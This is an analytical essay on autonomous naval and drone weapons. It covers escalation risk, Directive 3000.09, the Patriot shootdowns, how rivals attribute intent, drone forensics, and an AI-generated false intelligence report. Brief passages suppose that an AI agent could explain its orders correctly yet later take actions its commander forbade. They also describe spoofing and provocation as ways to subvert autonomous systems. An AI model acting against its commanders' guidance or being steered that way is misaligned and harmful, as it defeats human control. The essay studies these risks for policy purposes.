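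This arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble real encounters, but a neighbour probing the boat will look for situations unlike the trials. Scharre argues that better testing makes failures rarer, but that in complex systems some are inevitable over a long enough period. AI companies have had similar trouble. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had not captured, then built new tests from those failures and restored limited access. A navy can also build new tests from its failures, but the first failure may cause a crisis.

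Governments also have reasons to test less than they could. Horowitz and Scharre expect rivals to cut testing short for fear of falling behind, especially just before and during wars. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

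### Operators and the Patriot shootdowns

Operators receive the tested machine, a manual and the day's orders, and choose the machine's settings. If they do not know what a setting will do in the conditions they face, the machine may not do what they or their commander intended. The best-documented case involves the Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them with or without an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

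On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification transponder, got no answer, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in May 2004, identified several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when they should have covered only the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relayed messages through another unit and lacked a full picture of nearby air traffic. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the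 system, and they had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A day later, an American F-16's instruments indicated that a hostile radar had locked on to the plane. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and damaged it. On 2 April another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for a ballistic missile and shot it down. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that a commander had ordered the launchers made ready but had not ordered anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

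The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record and published a summary in January 2005. Its task force found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed badly and that air-defence systems shared too little information. It also criticised the Patriot's operating procedure, which was largely automatic and run by operators whom the army had taught to trust the software. That procedure suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to produce at least one error. The task force wanted operators to have more control.

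Scharre calls the person who must approve each attack a natural fail-safe. The Tornado case shows how weak that safeguard can be. The crew approved the shot, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the computer that had misclassified it. The F/A-18 case supports him better. The machine was set to fire when the commander wanted to prepare, and a separate approval step would have given somebody a chance to notice the difference.

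### Out of contact

While the boat is on patrol, it should send its position and video to the base, and the base should send back corrections. Without a link, the base can't send any. Even with a good link, corrections are delayed because an operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what, and send a command.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of Directive 3000.09, sets the American rule for this situation. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or request operator input before continuing. A boat whose communications are jammed cannot request input, so it must end the engagement.

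That rule is sensible, but the war in Ukraine has given armies a strong incentive to build weapons that keep operating after they lose contact with their operators. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence says can find and attack targets where radio control is impossible. The Ukrainian drones that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight and home in on targets after losing their pilots' signal, although operators had picked the final target groups. Jamming used to be a fairly safe way to stop a remotely controlled weapon, but it may cut off a weapon of this type from its supervisor without stopping it.

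An operator's decision can also go out of date before the weapon reaches its target. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is doubtful whether they are still attacking the target that a person approved, because the commander chose a formation that no longer exists.

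### When policy changes during a patrol

If the two governments agree overnight to keep armed vessels away from the shoal, the president's decision should lead to a recall, but the boat cannot receive the order and keeps operating under the previous day's policy. The Iranian missile crews who worked from general instructions in March may have been in a similar position, although they could hear about a change in policy on the news.

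Speed, like distance, can weaken the link between commander and machine. Horowitz and Scharre report that Chinese and American writers have imagined combat that moves faster than people can follow. Machines might then keep exchanging fire after their leaders had agreed to stop, and an accident could grow into a battle before anyone could intervene.

Engineers can limit the problem by programming the boat to return home unless the base renews its orders every six hours. At 30 knots, it can still travel 180 nautical miles before the orders lapse. A shorter limit gives the government more control but also lets the neighbour send the boat home by jamming its communications for a few hours. Some governments may not want to be able to recall the boat, because an attack that nobody can call off makes a convincing threat.

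### Other machines

The patrol boat's designers know its rules, but it may meet a boat whose rules they have never seen. Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers used programs that based the price of a textbook on flies on each other's prices. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each round of repricing therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached more than $23 million before somebody noticed.

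The same arithmetic applies to autonomous boats from two rival navies. If one boat responds to each approach by closing at a times the other's speed, and the other responds at b times, each exchange multiplies the speed by a × b. When that product is greater than one, the boats converge faster and faster until they reach top speed or collide. Either rule might look prudent to the officer who approved it. Testing the boats together could reveal the fault, but rivals do not share their software. A human captain would probably see the absurdity and slow down, though captains have also collided while refusing to give way.

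### Interference by an enemy

An enemy can feed the boat's software false data without altering the software. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin, with the owner's consent, broadcast false GPS signals to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. The instruments showed the yacht drifting off course, and when the crew corrected for this, they steered it off its true course without setting off any alarm. If someone did this to the patrol boat, it could open fire on the wrong side of a border while its log showed it in home waters.

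An easier method is to learn the boat's rules and then trigger them. A third country that wanted a quarrel between the two neighbours could fire towards the boat from behind the coastguard ship and wait for it to fire back. In June 2026 Senator Gallego's office published a letter asking Hegseth whether the Pentagon had assessed attempts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons. Gallego worried that the United States could lose its bases and overflight rights in allied countries because of such incidents.

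Directive 3000.09 lists jamming, false signals and decoys as causes of failure, along with coding errors and unanticipated situations. Grouping them together makes sense for engineers, who have to prepare for all of them. But the difference matters to a government explaining itself to a neighbouring state, because it is at fault for a coding error, whereas false signals are an attack by someone else.

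### What the records leave out

After the shot, the owner's government needs the boat's sensor recordings and a log of the software's conclusions to find out what happened. If the coastguard ship sank the boat, both may have been lost with it. If the boat survived, the log may show that the software rated the ship hostile with a score of 0.91, but not why. Engineers can rerun the encounter using a recording of a learned system's inputs, but only if they also kept the exact version of the software and all its settings.

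The Tornado inquiry had advantages that few investigations of a shooting between rivals would have, since the Patriot's crew were alive and the two governments were allies. Even so, the board could say only that a power failure was the most likely reason the aircraft's transponder was silent. If the records of an attack are poor, a government may sincerely deny ordering it and still be unable to say which part of its own chain between commander and machine caused it. It also cannot tell whether its other boats will do the same.

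### Why a response written in advance ties a commander's hands

Every part of this chain can work and the commander can still regret the result, because staff who write a response in advance are choosing for a whole class of events before seeing any of them. Suppose the boat's sensors cannot distinguish a warning shot from a badly aimed attack. If the staff set the boat to return fire, it will turn some warnings into battles. If they set it to hold fire, a neighbour that works this out can seize the boat without risk. A captain on the spot can decide at the time, holding fire on a quiet day but shooting back if the same coastguard ship sank a fishing boat that morning. The neighbour has a reason to be careful because it cannot be sure which he will do.

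The rule also continues to reflect the political situation in which it was written. A government that wants a milder rule during a crisis can send one to boats that are in contact, but the directive requires new tests after any change to the software, and a fresh review by senior officials if the targets or mission differ substantially from what they approved. Although the directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly, leaders may still have to choose between an old rule they no longer like, a new one that nobody has tested properly, and recalling the boats, which the neighbour may take for a retreat. Horowitz and Scharre have this in mind when they write that commanders who use such systems in a crisis "tie their own hands".

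Written orders bind human crews too, but a captain can set them aside when they clearly no longer fit the situation. Horowitz and Scharre consider this freedom an advantage in managing escalation, but it also allowed two Soviet generals to shoot down an American plane over Cuba.

### Understanding an order and acting on it

A machine that understood the purpose of its orders would avoid some of these difficulties, and language models have made the 2021 claim that no machine could do so out of date. Given the president's guidance and the case of the coastguard ship towing a disabled fishing boat, a current language model can recommend letting the ship pass and explain why. Engineers who put such a model on the patrol boat would not have to foresee the tow, because they could tell the model the purpose of the patrol, as an admiral tells a captain.

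But a model that understands its guidance may still not follow it, just as the disobedient officer in Feaver's theory understands his orders. A model can also go wrong while pursuing the task it was given. OpenAI warns that because long-running models persist at difficult problems, they have more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

This warning does not apply to every weapon. A cheap drone may recognise targets with a small image classifier that repeats one brief task. The warning matters more for systems that plan. Just Security mentions what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out operations of several steps. Such an agent could explain its guidance correctly at the start and, many steps later, still do something its commander would have forbidden, so a correct explanation is poor evidence that the model will follow the guidance.

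The most capable models run in data centres, so a patrol boat would have to carry a weaker model or connect to a stronger one by radio, and the radio may be the first thing to fail.

### Human crews make mistakes too

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept these weaknesses and reply that human crews are no better. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread their screens, and the Russian pilot over the Black Sea apparently mistook a controller's remark for permission to fire. Software does not get angry, and it applies the same rule at the end of a long patrol as at the beginning. Scharre, who worries about these weapons, grants that people commit deliberate atrocities and that automation may well outperform them under normal conditions, as autopilots have.

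The defenders are right about tasks that somebody can state exactly and test often, such as staying south of a line, provided the navigation is sound, or never firing first. A boat with a lock that prevents it from firing first may follow that rule more reliably than any crew. A fixed limit may therefore work better than judgment for the half of the president's guidance that forbids starting a war. The case for machines is also stronger when a missile is seconds away and a person could do little except approve the computer's proposal.

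Critics of autonomous weapons are right about encounters that are rare, ambiguous or political. No test will have included every disabled fishing boat or an hour-old ceasefire. The half of the guidance about defending a claim depends on such cases, because it requires judging how much firmness will be enough.

Consistency also has a drawback. If a hundred crews meet the same unfamiliar signal, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for an attack, on average one crew will fire. If a hundred boats instead share software with a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes them all fire at that signal, the average is still one boat, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none fires and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. Scharre warns of such failures, in which large numbers of weapons go wrong at once. A government can apologise for one shot, but a hundred on the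 same morning would look like a campaign. However, once engineers have found the fault, they can correct it in every boat they can reach, whereas nobody can correct the judgement of a hundred captains in the same way.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has tried to address several of these weaknesses through regulation. One stated purpose of Directive 3000.09 is to make unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. The directive defines an engagement as unintended if American forces attack anyone or anything that the commander or operator did not mean to target, or if they cause unacceptable harm to bystanders. Besides the rule about breaking off an engagement or seeking the operator's input, the directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions off.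 Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins, and three must approve them again before they enter service.

The directive calls for an acceptable risk of failure, rather than no risk, while the weapon still does its job. It notes that a weapon could achieve the lowest possible risk only by never engaging anything.

The directive's definition of an unintended engagement also leaves a gap, because it refers to the targets that commanders and operators intended, not to what political leaders wanted. If an operator tells the patrol boat to stop a certain coastguard ship by force, and it does, the engagement counts as intended even if the president would have been appalled. The directive also does not apply to unarmed systems, although an unarmed drone that strays over a border can start a crisis too.

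The exemptions matter particularly for boats. A weapon needs no senior review if an operator supervises it and it defends an uncrewed vessel against "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. A gun that protects the patrol boat from hostile drones would probably qualify. The directive does not specify whether a crewed ship counts as materiel. It also classes a weapon as supervised if its design allows an operator to intervene, so a boat can be approved on that basis and then lose its supervisor to jamming on the first day. In cases of urgent military need, officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review, and they are most likely to do so in a crisis.

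The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered it to do so. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to issue an update and called for annual reviews after that. Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the Arms Control Association, so the deadline was 3 September. The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum directs the department to adopt AI faster and also to keep it controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. This requirement corresponds to the second of Scharre's two abilities, while the memorandum's calls for reliability and testing bear on the first.

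Congress may write some of the requirements into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill under which autonomous weapons would need a means of intervention or termination, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology but would also require it to keep a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

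## What an outside observer can and cannot see

A central store of failure reports might help the Pentagon understand its own machines, but a foreign government would have no access to it. After the patrol boat fires, the neighbour has a damaged coastguard ship, the crew's account, some radar tracks and perhaps a video. At least four explanations fit that evidence, and the right response depends on which one is true.

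### Four explanations for one shot

| Explanation | What happened on the owner's side | What the neighbour might sensibly do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered attack | A commander told the boat to fire on the coastguard ship | Retaliate, or threaten to do so next time |
| Standing rule in the wrong setting | The boat answered a warning shot under its return-fire rule | Demand a different rule, and stop firing warning shots near such boats |
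| Malfunction | A damaged sensor reported an attack that never took place | Protest, claim compensation and ask for repairs |
| Enemy interference | A third country fed the boat false signals | Look for the third country, perhaps with the owner's help |

The coastguard crew would describe all four cases in much the same way. The boat came closer, its gun turned and fired for a few seconds, and the boat left. A careful crew might suspect a return-fire rule if the boat fired a second after their warning shot, or a bad sensor if its shots hit empty water. But a commander who ordered an attack may have set the boat to wait for a pretext, and a bad sensor can report gunfire from a spot where there is a real ship.

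The explanations also overlap, because a third country can interfere with the boat simply by provoking it into applying its return-fire rule.

Jonathan Panter, a former naval officer, argues in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* that the more a vessel does by itself, the harder it is to tell whether anyone intended what it did on a particular occasion. This is so even though its behaviour becomes easier to trace to its programming. A navy that programs a patrol boat to return fire certainly means it to do so, but a neighbouring state cannot tell from the programming whether anyone meant the boat to fire at a particular ship on a particular day.

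### What a rival can check

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) sorts the facts about an uncrewed system by whether a rival could verify them. Tom Shugart, its author, was looking for rules that the United States and China might both accept. He expected that any rule about facts neither side could check would lead to suspicion of cheating, "real or imagined".

An outside observer can check much of a system's outward behavior. If the observer can detect the system, it can track the system's position, speed and course, and read its markings and lights. It can also record what the system broadcasts, such as a voice warning or the position signals that ships and aircraft transmit, and compare this with its own radar. For some systems, a close look will show whether they are armed and with what. Over many routine encounters, an observer can also learn whether systems keep to agreed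 rules.

CNAS lists these facts as hard to verify:

- whether a person is steering the system or the software is acting alone
- the rules of engagement for extreme situations, such as whether it will use lethal force when another vessel attacks it or comes too close
- how the owner will react if someone damages, seizes or destroys it
- whether a state operates it or a company does so on the state's behalf, as Saildrone has done for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf
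- which state owns or controls it, since manufacturers have sold the same models to several countries
- how many such systems are in the area, because many are small and easy to hide
- whether it is carrying a nuclear weapon

The list is one analyst's judgement, and nobody tested it by asking observers to guess, but the reasoning behind its first two items is sound. Because "autonomy is mostly a function of software", a boat that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that a person steers from shore. Panter similarly argues that a rival in a crisis may be unable to tell whether a vessel's operators can still call it back.

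Arms inspectors have had to tell apart weapons that look the same from outside before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons they gave off. A return-fire rule produces no physical signal that an inspector could measure from a passing ship.

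An observer can watch how the boats behave in routine encounters, but will learn little from even many of them about how a boat responds to gunfire. A neighbour could find out by provoking one, which CNAS mentions in a footnote as a way of gathering intelligence about a machine's programming. This is risky because the boat may shoot, and its owner will probably take the provocation for the harassment it sent the boat to resist.

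Even the facts an outside observer can check are less certain than they seem. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, a study of uncrewed vessels and maritime law, assumes that states can easily misrepresent or hide what they do at sea because the sea is vast and harsh. She also notes that many uncrewed vessels serve both civilian and military purposes and often carry payloads that crews can swap, so a boat that carried survey equipment last month may carry a weapon now. An observer also cannot always be certain that a boat has no crew. Panter expects that for years, possibly decades, navies will put small crews on vessels that look uncrewed.

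The CNAS list includes ownership, but in the patrol boat story the neighbour's leaders already know whose boat fired. If several countries in the same sea had bought that model, the leaders might have to establish whose boat it was before judging whether the firing was intended.

### What investigators can learn from wreckage

If the coastguard captures the boat, or it sinks in shallow water, engineers can open it. Ukraine has done this often, and its findings show how much investigators can infer from hardware.

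In June 2026 Colonel Oleksandr Zaruba, of a Ukrainian state institute that tests weapons, displayed the remains of Russian drones and missiles at a press conference. According to LB.ua's *How Russia is modernising the weapons used in attacks on civilians* (2026), some of the 2026 Geran-2 attack drones, the Russian version of the Iranian Shahed, carried 4G modems and SIM cards so that operators could change their route over mobile networks. Others contained small commercial computers, and modems for passing data between drones. Such parts are good evidence of what a drone could do. The article describes their purpose more tentatively. It says that cameras were "presumably" for reconnaissance, and that a Geran-2 found in December 2025 with an air-to-air missile attached had the "apparent purpose" of hunting Ukrainian aircraft. Zaruba thought the Russians added such equipment partly to give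 a false impression of what the drones could do.

Finding a modem in a drone tells investigators that a person could have controlled it, but not whether anyone did. The Russian V2U, for example, can reportedly choose its own targets, but Ukrainian intelligence told Calibre Defence that a person can also fly it by video over the Ukrainian mobile network. Investigators who find its modem and SIM card therefore still do not know whether a person was flying it on its last mission.

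A missing part can be better evidence of whether a person was in control. TechRadar reports that a Russian Molniya drone that struck a Ukrainian facility had a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, concluded that it probably navigated and chose its target without an operator. An antenna can break off on impact, but if the drone never had one, nobody could have been steering it at the end.

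How a drone behaves can also mislead people about its autonomy. Zaruba described two V2Us working with a reconnaissance drone that found targets for them and relayed their signals. When Ukrainian forces shot the reconnaissance drone down, both V2Us crashed, which is odd for a weapon known for attacking where radio control is impossible. The operators may have set these two to depend on the relay, or the software may have failed. Either way, an observer who knew only the model's reputation would have predicted their behavior wrongly.

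Investigators may learn more from the machine's memory than from its parts. *Drone Forensics* (Kovar and Bollö, 2021) explains that the logs of commercial drones usually contain the serial number, the software version, the launch and landing points, the route, and each switch between manual flight and flight along programmed waypoints. Such a log could settle whether a drone was under remote control, which CNAS considers very hard to determine from outside. NIST, the American standards institute, has described work in which specialists also recovered photos and videos and, on one model, a database containing the user's credit card details.

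Those are consumer products, and even their makers can shut investigators out. Kovar and Bollö recount that in October 2017, owners of one popular drone found that a software update had moved the flight logs to storage the owners could no longer reach. A navy has much stronger reasons to encrypt its logs or have them erased. Carelessness helps investigators, though, as with the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose software was unencrypted.

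A more basic limit is that part of the record was never on the drone. Kovar and Bollö note that the phone or tablet used as a ground station holds more information than the drone about what the user did, such as setting waypoints. The patrol boat's equivalent computers are in the owner's naval base, along with the minutes of the meeting where staff officers chose the return-fire rule. The neighbour might recover the rule and still not know whether those officers had ever considered warning shots.

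Some evidence recovered from the boat would come close to proving intent. If its memory held a target list with the coastguard ship's name and patrol schedule, few people would believe the boat had malfunctioned. A learned model would be less helpful, because rerunning the encounter on it would show what the software did but not what anyone intended.

Parts are also weak evidence of who launched a weapon. Euromaidan Press reports that an Iranian drone that struck a British base in Cyprus carried a Russian navigation module, which Ukrainian air defenders had first identified in December 2025. Iran may have bought the module, received it as a gift or obtained it from a smuggler, and none of these would mean that Russia had any part in the attack. All this evidence also depends on having the machine, so if the patrol boat fires and returns to base, the neighbour will have nothing to examine.

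### Which of the usual clues survive

Many of the clues observers use to judge a human force depend on people aboard who can speak, change their minds or suffer for what they did.

When the coastguard hails a crewed boat, somebody may answer, and a nervous apology from the bridge is evidence about what the crew intended. The autonomous boat may play a recorded warning or not respond. It also has no captain whom the neighbour might overhear asking for permission to fire. The neighbour may detect a burst of encrypted data sent to the boat just before the shot, but this could be an order to attack or a routine weather update.

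People ashore still talk, so this clue does not vanish completely. An intercepted call in which the owner's headquarters demands to know what the boat has done would still be excellent evidence that nobody there ordered the shot. But it would be harder than it used to be to convince anyone else that the recording was real, including the neighbour if the owner published it to clear itself. Frank Bradley, who heads American special operations forces, warned in August that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One (2026). He said his own staff had played tricks on him with fakes that most people could not have told from the real thing.

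Withdrawal reveals much less about intent when a boat is autonomous. If a crewed boat turns for home an hour after the neighbour's ambassador protests, somebody has probably given a new order. An autonomous boat may turn for home because its program sends it back after any exchange of fire, regardless of how its owner feels about the incident. If it stays and fires again, the owner may be unable to reach it.

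The neighbour also learns little from the rank of the people who approved the weapon. In the United States, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. Every shot by such a weapon can therefore be traced to a senior official, but the approval may be years old and cover a whole class of boats. The scale of an attack is ambiguous because boats with the same software can make the same mistake on the same morning. Timing remains useful, although the relevant date may be when the boat sailed rather than when it fired. If a boat had already been at sea for three weeks when talks were announced, it cannot have been sent to wreck them.

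After an autonomous boat attacks, the government that owns it has no captain to dismiss. It could punish the operator, the engineer who wrote the rule or the admiral who sent the boat, but each of them can plausibly blame the others. The government can still apologize and pay compensation, which is as much of a sacrifice as it would be with a crewed boat. Doing so shows that it wants to calm things down, but a government that ordered the attack and then changed its mind may want that too.

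A government can always deny ordering an attack by an autonomous weapon. Panter asks when a rival should believe the denial, which depends on what the government knows as well as whether it is honest. Technicians can examine an aerial drone within hours of an attempted hack, when it returns to base. Panter points out that uncrewed ships and submarines stay out much longer, with nobody aboard to look for the fault, so their owners will often find it harder to tell a breakdown from a cyberattack. These vessels may also lack the bandwidth to send their full logs home. An honest denial may therefore mean only that nobody has yet admitted to ordering the attack.

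Because the boat has no crew, a frightened or vengeful captain can't be responsible. But an angry operator could have changed its settings before it sailed, and the neighbour would find that no easier to see.

### A worked example

An example calculation shows how much losing these clues could matter. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often governments withdraw boats or dismiss officers after attacks they wanted and attacks they did not. Suppose the neighbour starts with even odds that the owner wanted the shot, then sees two things happen.

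| What the neighbour sees | Probability if the owner wanted the attack | Probability if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The crewed boat withdraws | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The owner dismisses the officer | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The autonomous boat makes a programmed withdrawal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The owner denies ordering the attack | 0.8 | 0.9 |

To update the odds, the neighbour divides the first probability by the second for each thing it sees and multiplies the results. For the crewed boat:

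odds = 1 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.1 ÷ 0.6) = 1/24

That is one chance in 25, or 4 per cent, that the owner wanted the attack. For the autonomous boat:

odds = 1 × (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.8 ÷ 0.9) = 8/9

That is 8 in 17, or about 47 per cent. The neighbour has learned nothing from the withdrawal and very little from the denial, since a guilty government would probably have issued a denial too.

The neighbour then has to decide whether to retaliate. Let p be the probability that the owner wanted the attack, L the cost of leaving a real attack unanswered, and W the cost of punishing an accident. Retaliation looks worthwhile when

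p × L > (1 − p) × W

or, rearranged, when L ÷ W is greater than (1 − p) ÷ p. With the crewed boat, the neighbour would have to believe that ignoring a real attack was more than 24 times as costly as punishing an accident. With the autonomous boat, about 1.1 times would be enough. A government that feared looking weak only slightly more than it feared a needless fight would shoot back.

The same numbers show why a deliberate warning may fail. If the crewed boat holds its position and its officer keeps his job, the odds that the owner wanted the shot rise to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If the autonomous boat stays and its owner issues no denial, they rise only to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. An owner that wanted the neighbour to take the shot seriously would have to claim it openly, but governments often use military signals to avoid making such statements.

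When the evidence is weak, the neighbour's conclusion depends mostly on what it already believed. If it had started out 80 per cent sure that the owner was hostile enough to order an attack, the crewed boat's withdrawal and the officer's dismissal would have lowered that figure to 14 per cent. The evidence from the autonomous boat would have lowered it only to 78 per cent.

The example somewhat overstates how much the evidence about the crewed boat shows, because it treats the withdrawal and the dismissal as independent. A government that wanted the attack and wants to hide it might arrange both. If such a government, having withdrawn the boat, would dismiss the officer three times in ten instead of one in ten, the crewed boat's figure rises from 4 to 11 per cent, and the ratio needed for retaliation falls from 24 to 8. The gap between the two boats narrows but remains large. The example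 also simplifies the choice, since a government deciding whether to retaliate can instead protest, wait or send more ships. Waiting is most useful when better evidence is coming, and with the autonomous boat there may be none.

### The observer's own mistakes

The neighbour in the example saw everything correctly, but real observers sometimes respond to events that never happened. On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them. CNAS attributes the reports to bad weather, false radar returns and high tension, and says the attack appears to have been "completely imaginary". The officer commanding the patrol soon cabled that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful, but President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam the same night. The defence secretary also appears to have misled Congress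 in order to widen the war, so the episode was not purely a mistake.

Even with accurate sensors, people may see purpose in movements that have none. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes this as an evolved habit. If a patrol boat circles towards a ship because its rudder is jammed, many sailors will feel that it is stalking them. They may also not know how to respond. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a review of naval experience by an American research organisation, warns that crews' instructions for dealing with a foreign uncrewed system may be vague, unpractised or out of date. If the coastguard mishandled the encounter, its report may leave that out.

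Observers increasingly use AI to interpret what they collect, which adds another source of error. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a case from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the American military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed troops prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

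According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently hid how weak the finding was, and the American military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for checking AI-produced material.

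The account comes from four anonymous people. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of the four said the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration, since China could have answered a boarding with a protest. The error also concerned a ship's cargo, not a government's intentions. But an analyst who has to explain why an autonomous boat fired will have similarly incomplete evidence, be under similar pressure and probably use similar tools. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information that shapes their view of events.

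Errors of this kind weaken even good clues. If the neighbour's reports about whether the crewed boat has withdrawn are wrong one time in five, a reported withdrawal should reduce the odds that an attack was intended by a factor of about two instead of four, but leaders who do not know the error rate will still divide the odds by four.

If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have been the outside observer. Its leaders would have seen armed Americans seize a Chinese ship in the middle of a war and would have had to decide what Washington meant by it. The true explanation, that a chatbot had misread the cargo and nobody had checked, would have sounded to many of them like an excuse.

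## How governments have read real drone incidents

China never had to interpret that boarding, but since 2025 several European governments have had to decide what foreign drones were doing over their territory. Most of these drones flew routes that people had programmed before launch, and some may have taken guidance over a radio or mobile link. Only the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia apparently chose the object it attacked. The incidents show how governments judge a machine with no crew to question, but they cover only part of the wider problem. In most of them, governments were unsure whether somebody had sent the drones across a border or the drones had strayed, and the question of whether software had made a choice that no commander wanted hardly came up.

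### Russian drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, while Russia was attacking Ukraine, Russian drones entered Poland. The first crossed at about 11:30 p.m. and the last at about 6:30 a.m., according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026), which describes Polish military prosecutors' findings. Wreckage came down in five provinces. One drone got as far as Oleśno, near the Baltic coast, and another reached Mniszków, 300 km from the Belarusian border.

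Officials first reported 19 violations, then 21. Euromaidan Press' *Poland revises drone threat assessment* reports that in November General Maciej Klisz, Poland's operational commander, put the number at 23 and said that some drones had broken apart, which may have confused the count. Prosecutors counted more than 30, at 27 places. They traced the launches to mobile platforms in the Russian regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod and in occupied Ukraine, and found that several drones had crossed Belarus. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that the prime minister, Donald Tusk, at first said that most came from Belarus.

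The drones were Gerberas, cheap aircraft made of plywood and foam. Meduza's *Poland's unwanted visitors* explains that Russia typically uses them as decoys to overload Ukrainian air defences, which can track only a limited number of objects at once. A Gerbera normally flies between waypoints programmed before take-off, and no public evidence suggests that those over Poland chose targets.

The wreckage left no serious doubt about who owned the drones. Experts consulted by the BBC found that the engines, guidance systems and production codes matched those of known Russian models, according to EBU Spotlight's *Disinformation floods social media as Russian drones invade Polish airspace*. The purpose was harder to establish. A military analyst who writes as Colonel GSh noticed that a second fuel tank in the nose extended the drones' range beyond the usual 700 km (Cherevko (2025), in *Russian Gerbera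 drones reach Poland due to additional fuel tanks*). Gerberas found in Ukraine had no such tank, according to *Photos Show Russian Gerbera Drones Recovered in Poland Had Secret Long-Range Tanks* from United24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, and some analysts inferred that Russia had built a special version for flights against NATO territory. The tank is good evidence that somebody prepared these drones for an unusually long flight, but it doesn't show that they were meant for NATO territory. Lviv, in western Ukraine, is about 800 km from the Russian city of Bryansk, and a drone that can reach Lviv from there can also reach Poland.

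Some of the drones also contained SIM cards from Polish mobile networks. The drones' operators could have used the cards to reroute them, as with some Geran-2s, though Polish cards also work in Ukraine through roaming. Rzeczpospolita adds that modems with Polish and Lithuanian cards had turned up two months earlier. The routes are weaker evidence of intent. United24 Media's *What Were Russian Gerbera Drones Really Looking for in Poland?* points out that some drones passed near two long-range radar posts, but that thirty drones scattered over five provinces were bound to pass near something important.

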